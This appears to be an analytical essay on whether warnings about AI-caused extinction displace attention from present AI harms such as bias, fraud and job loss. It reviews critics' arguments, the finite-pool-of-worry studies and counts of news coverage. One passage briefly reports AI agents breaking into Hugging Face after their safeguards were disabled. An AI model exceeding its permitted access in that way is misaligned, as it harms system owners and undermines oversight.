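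Extinction can attract enormous attention, but it is less clear that it reliably draws more than other AI harms. The technology journalist Karl Bode complained in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI's real problems mostly make for a bad film. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, who thought Jacob Coxon's warning spread "because these kinds of things always do". But such warnings do not always spread. Nick Bostrom had made much the same case in a 2014 book, and Ball asked in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* why Coxon's posts had such an impact when the claims were old. He suggested that the posts may have been a final straw for people already uneasy about AI.

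Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the attention extinction gains come from other AI harms rather than from unrelated news. Richards and colleagues expected some of it to come from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, and that portion would not reduce attention to present AI harms. The essay also concedes that discussing rogue superintelligence can draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, which is a reason to expect attention to extinction to bring at least some attention to present harms.

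The argument's unstated premise, that the total attention given to AI is fixed, is most plausible where an institution has already reserved a set amount of time or money for AI. A newspaper may have one AI reporter, a summit may last two days, and a legislature may be willing to pass only one AI bill a year. In those cases, time spent on extinction leaves less for bias. The premise is weaker for the front page or the general public, where AI competes with every other subject.

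Richards and colleagues also described a conflict between policy aims that would remain even if governments had unlimited time and attention. Limits on publishing AI models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but they could make it harder to keep AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

They then claimed that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "[t]he converse is not true." Finite attention cannot justify this asymmetry, because time spent on bias is also unavailable for work on extinction, so the claim has to rest on the kind of work involved. The essay argues that practical work on present problems, such as manipulation by AI, would also block the routes to extinction, whereas planning for superintelligence yields few measures anyone can use now. Catastrophic risk researchers would dispute this, since auditing a system for racial bias does little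 to show how to control a machine more capable than its makers. The essay also allows that some catastrophic risk research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would help in the short term.

Whether extinction warnings took attention from present harms is a separate question from whether that was bad. Richards and colleagues thought extinction extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. They compared it to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which governments sensibly spend little. They also warned against a version of Pascal's wager, in which someone multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss and concludes that extinction outweighs everything else. Evan Hubinger estimated the probability at more than 10% within a decade, which is high enough to make extinction a priority without assuming an infinite loss. Someone who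 shares his estimate could agree that the warnings took attention from bias and think the shift was justified.

### The company-interest argument

The finite-attention argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Richards and colleagues thought most people warning of extinction were sincere but had not considered the side effects. Other critics added that AI companies benefit from the warnings, and some said the companies encourage them for that reason.

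One supposed benefit of extinction warnings for AI companies is publicity. In *Why Big Tech pretends AI is dangerous* (2023), Dunn argued that claiming to own a doomsday device proves a company's power to investors. An opinion article in Undark said "Doomsaying is great marketing". It predicted that action on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less than reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

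The other supposed benefit to companies is weaker regulation of what they do now. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of Timnit Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They pointed to the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in summer 2023, which they considered toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers.

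Critics most often pointed to Sam Altman. In May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, he suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its planned AI law, though he withdrew the remark within days. The sociologist Jenna Burrell noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Tech Policy Press) that the law dealt with present concerns, including privacy, copyright and police use of AI. The Nation added that Altman's own proposal would have limited AI development to companies able to invest in safety, which would protect established firms from new competitors.

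The evidence that such warnings work as publicity is thin. Dunn's main example was Facebook, whose shares rose 4.5% in 2018 as Mark Zuckerberg answered senators' questions about whether the company threatened democracy. Investors may have been relieved that the hearing went well for him. AI shares fell during the wave of extinction warnings in September 2026.

Companies' interests also differ. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". The heads of most of the largest technology companies have dismissed or played down the risk, though they would have had good reason to spread fear of extinction if it reliably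 sold AI. Licensing might suit a leading laboratory and harm its smaller rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen agreed with many critics of Big Tech that the proposed rules could create a cartel of government-approved companies, but he wanted developers to build as fast as possible and also opposed controls on bias.

The main reply to the company-interest argument is that many warnings came from people who had left the companies or wanted to restrain them. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite worldwide halt, which would end the business of every leading laboratory. Some critics of the industry have also used its warnings to argue against it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published during the September 2026 surge,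 asked why ruthless private companies should have so much power over the future.

This reply makes it hard to treat extinction warnings in general as a sales technique, but it does not refute the narrower claim that companies benefit from the warnings whatever the speaker intended. A 2024 California bill offered a partial test. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it before the governor vetoed it. Critics can reasonably say that the companies welcomed the warnings only while they led to no binding rules. But the bill shows that concern about catastrophe can lead legislators to propose such rules.

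### The critics of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation revived the argument within two days. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) said that the industry's apocalyptic claims served to "misdirect both opposition and regulation". Five other prominent critics agreed that extinction was getting too much attention, but disagreed about how seriously to take the risk, who was at fault and what people were overlooking.

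Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, held views closest to those of the people giving the warnings. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he complained that the subject left no room for anything else, including policies to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wanted more attention to AI's benefits, such as its potential as a tutor, though most critics focused on near-term harms would not count the neglect of those benefits as a loss.

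The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not expect machines to try to take over any time soon, but he thought the people warning of it were sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his posts as testimony about what people inside the companies believe. He mainly blamed the campaigners, arguing that a decade of their warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful because investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts the end of humanity. The companies' products and sales also improved over that period, so the growth in investment does not show that the warnings caused it.

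In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) considered it a waste of time to speculate about what executives believed. She argued that their warnings were "highly convenient" whether or not they were sincere, and found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Coxon's resignation is a simpler explanation, because Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in the days after his posts, whereas opposition to data centres had been building for months.

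Ball, like Marcus, thought that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. He was more troubled by journalists, who rarely asked how Hubinger had reached his 10% figure, and by an industry that had set the terms of the debate. He listed fraud, AI-generated sexual images of children, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that urgently needed laws.

Ball also argued that the language of the warnings shifts responsibility from companies to machines. Many reporters said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. On this view, extinction talk can change how people understand an event without reducing coverage of it. The break-in received plenty of attention, but more as a sign of future catastrophe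 than as a present security failure.

Bode was the most dismissive. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he called the prospect of extinction by software "completely unsubstantiated", although he accepted that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid. He thought it was a worse problem that American regulators no longer functioned, and that the press was ignoring this. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he argued that doomsday stories let news organisations attract readers without challenging the wealthy and powerful. He also thought these stories exaggerated what AI could do, prepared the way for laws that protect large companies, and distanced executives from their own decisions. Much of the coverage Bode thought was missing was not about AI, so counting AI stories would not detect its loss.

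### What the view predicts

If extinction warnings displaced attention to present harms, the effect should appear on at least some of the five agendas.

| Agenda | What displacement predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| News | Fewer stories about present harms during or after a surge | Extinction stories replace unrelated news, or lead to more stories about present harms |
| Public concern | People who read about extinction become less worried about bias, fraud or job loss | Their worry about present harms stays the same or rises |
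| Law | Governments delay, weaken or drop rules on present harms while they work on future dangers | Rules on present harms go ahead on schedule, or one law covers both |
| Grants | Funders move money from near-term harms work to catastrophic risk work | Catastrophic risk work grows on new money, while other grants continue |
| Research | Researchers leave near-term harms work, or new ones choose catastrophic risk work instead | Both fields grow, with few people switching |

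Researchers at the University of Zurich have tested the prediction about public concern in experiments.

If the company-interest argument is right, companies should also support rules on future dangers more readily than rules on their present conduct, and the rules that pass should burden small developers more than large ones. Bode expected the next laws to protect the industry, and wrote in late September 2026 that "nothing changed" after the surge. Two weeks was too short to judge, because legislation and grants often take months or years. Any displacement in laws or funding could appear long after news coverage had shifted to other topics.

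## The case that the two concerns grow together, or do not affect each other

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained that people on both sides of the distraction argument asserted their views without checking them. He accepted that attention is finite, but thought that concern about extinction might draw it from subjects unrelated to AI, or even lead people to AI's other harms. A reporter who starts covering AI because of Geoffrey Hinton may go on to write about facial recognition, and a lawmaker who calls a hearing on extinction may also hear about fraud. A donor new to the subject may find several AI causes worth supporting.

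Newsrooms can also assign more reporters to a subject when it becomes bigger news. Far more journalists covered Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 than before it. This weakens the argument that a newspaper with one AI reporter must choose between covering extinction risk and covering bias, except in the first days of a surge in interest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and considers extinction a serious danger, made a stronger case in 2025 that the two concerns grow together. He argued that explaining a new reason to fear something rarely makes people less afraid of its other aspects, and often makes them more afraid. He allowed some exceptions. People with a fixed budget for reducing harm have to choose between the concerns, and some remedies for present systems would fail on more capable ones. Political opponents who hear a list of worries may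 also attack the weakest and ignore the rest.

Mowshowitz also thought that one camp could damage the other's reputation. In his view, hostility to "AI ethics" had made even the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration, so work on catastrophic risk was suffering from its association with work on near-term harms. He gave little evidence for this, but if he is right, grouping the two concerns together can hurt as well as help.

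Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI, said publicly that he had been wrong to worry that one concern would distract from the other. He had feared this would happen both in individual opinion and in the coalitions that lobby for policy, but thought that neither fear had come true. He wrote that the two camps had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

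### Grunewald's evidence

Grunewald looked at five kinds of evidence from the months after the warnings of spring 2023:

- President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss.
- Google searches for present harms, and for the people and organisations working on them, mostly held steady or rose.
- Prominent advocates of near-term harms work gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
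- The Ford and MacArthur foundations made new grants to organisations working on present harms.
- Environmentalism, where concern about distant catastrophe also exists alongside concern about present damage, offered a partial parallel.

He called each kind of evidence weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe concern about extinction had not so far taken attention or resources from present harms. He also disclosed that he was closer to the catastrophic risk camp. Readers can take that into account, and they can check most of his data because it came from public sources.

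His evidence gives more reason to doubt that one concern displaces the other than to believe that the two grow together. Work on present harms could have kept its grants and followers without any help from the extinction warnings. Most of the estimated effects in his search data could not be distinguished from zero, which fits the view that the two concerns do not affect each other at least as well as the view that they grow together.

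Grunewald came to think that the dispute about distraction was unimportant. He argued that if the camps agreed on how likely and how large the risks were, they would no longer disagree about whether extinction was a distraction. That is a good answer to whether a shift in attention would be justified. But a campaigner against biased software still needs to know whether the next open letter will make it harder or easier for her to be heard, and she can't work that out from the size of the risks.

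### Attention that follows events

Few people argue as a general theory that the two concerns don't affect each other, but this is the default hypothesis because it assumes the least. On this view, incidents, product launches, elections and donors' earlier commitments moved the agendas, and coverage followed. The deepfakes of Taylor Swift would have been news in January 2024 even if no one had warned of extinction. Bereaved families and their lawyers chose when to sue chatbot companies.

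The two concerns could also be independent even though attention to both camps grew at once. If ChatGPT's popularity created demand for stories about both bias and extinction, coverage of both would have risen without either helping the other.

To tell complementarity from independence, researchers could compare coverage of similar incidents at different times. Suppose police wrongly arrest someone because of a facial recognition error. If complementarity is right, the arrest should get more coverage a few days after an extinction warning than it would in a quiet month. If displacement is right, it should get less, and if independence is right, the warning should make no difference. But incidents differ and there have been few large warnings, so a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect, and failing to find one would not prove independence.

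The clearest argument that the two concerns do not affect each other is about funding. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Daron Acemoglu, the blogger Scott Alexander asked what donors to work on catastrophic AI risk would fund if they stopped. He expected the Long-Term Future Fund to turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Elon Musk to turn to another project of his own. He did not expect either to fund work on algorithmic bias. Alexander suggested that Acemoglu might do better to seek money from people already paying to fight unemployment.

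Alexander applied the economists' distinction between complements and substitutes to attention. Concern about police brutality probably increases concern about police faking evidence, so the two are complements. Concern about obstruction in Congress and concern about COVID-19 in poor countries have little effect on each other, even though both need newspaper space. He found it implausible that near-term and long-term AI risk would be almost the only concerns that are substitutes, where more attention to one means less for the other.

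His police example works partly because the same people tend to oppose both brutality and faked evidence, so an interview with one of them helps both causes. The best-known spokespeople on AI are more divided. An hour-long television interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the standing of someone who disagrees with Timnit Gebru about what matters most, even if viewers come away more suspicious of AI companies in general.

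Alexander also found an exception to his own rule. Some disability activists want money moved from research into cures to social support, and their demand makes sense because one agency or charity may pay for both. A public research agency with a fixed AI budget is in the same position. His argument therefore applies best to private donors with settled missions, and applies less to public funders or to donors who had no view on AI until the warnings of 2023.

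### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. If this is true of AI, alarm about extinction should reduce concern about bias and fraud.

Evidence that one worry can displace another includes an experiment with Argentine farmers, described by Weber (2006) in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. The farmers considered two versions of the same planting decision, the second of which added a forecast of unfavourable weather, and rated their worry about politics, the weather and prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, their worry about the weather rose, as expected, but their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had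 not changed. Within each version, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of about −0.5. Weber reports no similar fall in worry about prices, which are more closely connected to a bad season than politics is.

Researchers could run a much larger test when COVID-19 suddenly dominated the news. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 became more prominent, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

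*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too, which the researchers summed up as "worry begets worry". More news about COVID-19 was associated with less news about terrorism and climate change, but with more about unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was plainly affecting. Zhu's finding about the recession followed the same pattern.

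British data also show attention to climate change falling while worry barely changed. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people considered climate change, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. School strikes and Australian wildfires were also in the news between the surveys and could have offset some loss of concern.

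A fall in the proportion of posts about a topic might only mean that people were posting more about everything else. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) checked for this using links that Americans shared on Facebook. The typical daily proportion of links mentioning climate change fell by 80% in spring 2020, from 0.25% to 0.05%, and the number of such links also fell sharply. Both rose again that autumn during record wildfires, then dropped back.

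Not all the evidence agrees. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets and found that people expressed less fear and anxiety about the climate when COVID-19 surged. The pattern was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. The study measured what people chose to express in tweets rather than how worried they said they were in surveys, and those who kept tweeting about the climate may have differed from those who stopped. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry hypothesis mixed.

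If AI follows the more common pattern, an extinction warning could reduce the number of stories people see about bias without making them any less worried about it. An experiment that measured worry would not detect this displacement. But the comparison is imperfect, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, and the pandemic dominated daily life in a way no AI warning has.

### The comparison with environmentalism

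Environmental problems may be a closer comparison because, like bias and extinction, they belong to one broad subject. From 1961 to 2010, when interest in one kind of environmental problem surged on Swedish public television's main news programme, other kinds tended to get more attention too. Economic crises and wars did push environmental stories out of the news. The Swedish record fits complementarity, although a general rise in environmental concern could also have increased attention to all the problems at once.

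People who reject the distraction argument often add that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. Grunewald, who also rejects the argument, was less sure that this comparison supports his position. He thought a simpler explanation was that very few environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss the more speculative dangers of climate change. Those few do complain about how much attention the climate gets. In AI, many people who work on present harms completely reject the argument that AI could cause extinction, so there is more resentment whether or not extinction risk has drawn attention away from present harms.

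Grunewald also asked whether there ought to be more complaints that climate change distracts from air pollution. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes largely from the same emissions as climate change, yet climate change is the more famous cause. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, did not think climate change had been a distraction. By his account, rich countries turned to it after getting air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide has since fallen, but Grunewald pointed out that this could have happened even if climate change had taken attention away.

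Boscarino (2015), in *Paving the way or crowding out?*, examined American environmental groups after critics accused them of neglecting or abandoning older causes such as biodiversity. She found from their websites, accounts and staff interviews that climate change had moved to the top of their agendas. This shows that a related issue can overtake an older one within the same organisations, though it does not by itself show that biodiversity lost money or staff.

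### Falling shares and short-lived gains

Most of Grunewald's evidence concerns volume, which can grow even as a concern's share of attention falls. A smaller share of the news need not hurt anyone if more people than before read about wrongful arrests. Share matters more where the total is fixed, as with places on an advisory board.

The two concerns can grow together only if the extra attention also lasts long enough to be useful. Even climate change, which has specialist reporters and annual summits, has lost much of its coverage. Researchers at CU Boulder (2026) found that coverage fell 14% in 2025, which they attributed partly to newsroom cuts and partly to competition for limited space. The environmental news site Grist, using the same researchers' data, reported that coverage had fallen 38% since its 2021 peak. A new AI reporter may likewise write about bias for a few months and then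 be reassigned to another subject, such as a war.

Research on charity appeals shows that a short-term rise in support for other causes can be mistaken for complementarity. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found that major appeals increased giving to the charity concerned without reducing it later. Other charities also received more at first but less afterwards, because donors had only made their usual gifts sooner. The data covered 107,559 account holders' responses to six British disaster appeals, according to Civil Society's *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study*. Giving returned to normal 20 weeks after each launch.

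Grunewald wrote roughly six months after the extinction statement. He acknowledged that grants can take months to arrange, so some of the awards he counted may reflect decisions made before the warnings. A foundation might also bring a planned grant forward during a surge in attention and give less the next year.

There is evidence that donors sometimes move money between causes. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that foreign natural disasters increased Americans' charitable giving and reduced their political donations, while political advertising had the reverse effect. Those were individual donors, who can respond to the news the same day. Large foundations often commit money for years at a time, so they are slower to respond to a surge of attention to either cause.

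### What each view predicts

Both complementarity and independence allow near-term harms work to grow after an extinction warning. They differ on whether the warning helped.

| Agenda | If the concerns grow together | If they do not affect each other |
|---|---|---|
| News | Extra stories about present harms follow extinction warnings, even in weeks with no new incident | Stories about present harms follow incidents, lawsuits and elections |
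| Public concern | People who read about extinction become more worried about bias, fraud or job loss | Their worry about present harms stays the same |
| Law | Warnings speed up rules on present harms or add such rules to wider AI laws | Rules on present harms follow earlier drafts, elections and scandals |
| Grants | Donors who come to AI because of extinction also pay for near-term harms work | Each camp's donors keep to their existing plans |
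| Research | People who enter the field because of extinction also take up present harms | Each field grows or shrinks with its own funding, jobs and technical advances |

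## How much of the news coverage was about extinction

Between January 2022 and October 2024, about 7% of news articles that described negative effects of AI mentioned a threat to the survival of humanity or civilisation. Allaham and colleagues got this figure by using software to classify the risks in thousands of articles from 27 countries. Economic harm appeared in more than three times as many articles, and discrimination in nearly twice as many, so extinction did not dominate the news over the whole period. Critics who complain that extinction dominates the news usually have particular weeks in mind, however, and the most intense of those came in September 2026, almost two years after the period studied.

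### A count across 27 countries

The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms related to AI. After filtering the results and excluding pages that were missing or behind paywalls, they had 42,853 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 32,439 of these as describing an effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, producing the 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

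Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand. They began with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies, then added 16 categories for summaries that did not fit. One addition was existential risk, which they defined as the possibility that AI causes human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries. The researchers reported detailed results for six broad categories. In each of these, the model had found at least 70% of the examples that people had found.

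| Category | Typical subjects | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, harm to children | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
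| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. The low figure for environmental harm predates the surge in coverage of data centres.

Existential risk ranked fifth of these six categories but ninth of twelve in the full list, behind subjects such as technical failures and false information. Of all 47,731 summaries, 1,647 (3.5%) concerned existential risk. The 7.2% also leaves out articles that reported no harm. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of all those the researchers could read. The articles they could read include some that have little to do with AI, since the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

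Existential risk came up in about 9% of articles from Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region, and in 6.7% of those from North America. Africa had the lowest share. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The share reached 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but so few articles came from these outlets that a handful of stories could account for it.

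*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at political differences, using 12,385 articles from six countries. The articles came from the same database and months as the earlier study's, so the two studies are not independent evidence. They were sorted into the seven categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, none of which covers only extinction. The closest category, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Within it, left-leaning American outlets covered matters such as the weakness of ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction.

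Stories about discrimination and toxic content also differed by the outlets' political leaning. They made up 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets complained of answers skewed against conservatives, and of Google's Gemini model depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. A high figure for this category therefore does not mean that the concerns of researchers who study near-term harms got that much coverage.

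### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the real increase could have been smaller.

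Software then labelled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels. Because a warning could be about cheating in exams rather than extinction, two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and classified them independently. The table gives both annotators' counts.

| Sentences out of 200 (first annotator / second annotator) | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
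|---|---|---|
| All that present AI as a source of danger | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |

Sentences about extinction became more common, but those about other dangers together grew faster, so extinction's share of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous fell from about a third to about a quarter. This decline is less certain because many sentences were vague, and an unexplained reference to "the dangers of AI" may make some readers think of catastrophe. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9%, although their number rose from 15 to 100.

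The collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so it covers the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's interview but almost none of the response to the statement. The sentences from 2022 show that extinction was already a regular theme in AI news before the 2023 warnings. Some of the existential-risk articles in the global count, which begins in January 2022, would probably have appeared without those warnings.

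Opinion pages may give extinction more room than ordinary news does. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided the articles among themselves and judged that the core argument concerned a long-term risk in 11, a short-term risk in 31 and no risk in 32. Long-term risk made up 15% of the articles, about twice the share of existential risk in the global count. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish category included other hypothetical scenarios as well as extinction, and the total included articles about no risk.

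After ChatGPT's release, Swedish articles about short-term risk increased the most, while those about long-term risk rose more modestly. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles. People who worked in both industry and academia wrote two, and someone in industry wrote the other. No politician or non-governmental organisation wrote one. The authors of the 31 short-term articles were more varied:

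- academics wrote 14;
- people in industry wrote six;
- non-governmental organisations wrote five;
- politicians wrote three;
- people who worked in both industry and academia wrote three.

None of the academic computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. In a sample this small, one author can noticeably change the result.

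### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence about the years since. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (August 2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still "relatively small". The available figures mostly measure coverage of AI as a whole or of AI risk in general.

Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that AI consistently accounted for around 10% of coverage in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. Neither figure shows how much of the coverage was about extinction.

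*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, is more directly relevant. It found that coverage tended to be cautious and to emphasize everyday uses and current impacts more than speculative futures. The finding agrees with the global count, and it comes from the kind of newspaper that samples of free websites tend to miss.

Apparently nobody has yet published a count of extinction stories for September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the available counts end well before the largest surge in coverage. The closest substitute is *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), in which the media analysis company CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles from July to September. It found that fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. However, that fear could have been about hacking or unemployment instead of extinction, and the quarter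 also included the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Why a small share can look like dominance

In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) wrote that the danger of AI was the "consensus top story" on the three main American networks' evening newscasts on 14 September 2026. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media. In *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, a Fox News column, Graham (2026) likewise complained that Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas had led broadcasts with doomsday warnings. Both writers wanted to show that the networks were biased, but readers can check their claims about which story came first against the broadcasts.

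A lead story on television reaches millions of people who would never look for an article about AI. None of the content analyses above included television broadcasts, so their figures would leave out the most prominent coverage of extinction.

Critics outside American television had the same impression. Bode wrote that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software was about to kill everyone. In France, Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026) described a "panique médiatique" (media panic). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. These accounts are evidence that the topic was prominent, but none compares the number of extinction stories with the number about fraud or bias.

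Averages over long periods also hide short peaks. The global count covers about 148 weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction appears in 5% of articles about AI's harms in a normal week, but that in two exceptional weeks the number of articles about harms triples and half of them mention extinction. The average for the whole period would still be only 6.8%, which is close to the real average that Allaham and colleagues found. Yet someone who remembered those two weeks as being all about extinction would be exaggerating only slightly. The results Allaham and colleagues published combine all 34 months, so they don't show how high the real peaks were.

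A count of articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing mention at the end of a column. Many people see only the headline, which can be more alarming than the article. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. It also quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, who co-wrote the global count, on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His complaint is compatible with his own figures, because people can remember a dramatic subject even if few articles cover it.

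### How far to trust the counts

Leaving out paywalled newspapers is a serious gap because they broke some of the biggest extinction stories. *The New York Times* had Hinton's interview, and *The Wall Street Journal* had the exclusive on Coxon. Ryazanov and colleagues removed *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from their list of sites because of their paywalls. But *The New York Times* also published long accounts of the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine after conversations with chatbots, so it is hard to say whether leaving out these newspapers makes extinction coverage look more or less common than it was.

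The samples also rely heavily on English-language articles. The United States supplied 43% of the readable articles in the global count, and Latin America supplied none. For Japan, Germany and France, the researchers had only English articles, which may differ from what most people there read. The Swedish study avoids this problem but covers only opinion articles.

In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o found 95% of the summaries about existential risk, but a quarter of those it placed in the category belonged elsewhere. It counted about 48 cases where people had counted 38, so the figure of 7.2% is more likely to be too high than too low. It identified only 5% of the summaries that described no real harm.

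The instructions to GPT-4o in the researchers' appendix also contain an error. They define existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, which nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks. If the researchers used those exact instructions, the model must have relied mainly on the category's name. Its results on the hand-sorted sample suggest that this did little damage.

### What a small share means for displacement

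At least until October 2024, articles about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination were far more common than articles about existential risk. This rules out the most sweeping complaint, that the press as a whole abandoned present harms for extinction after the warnings of 2023. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the lost articles would have been few compared with those published about such harms.

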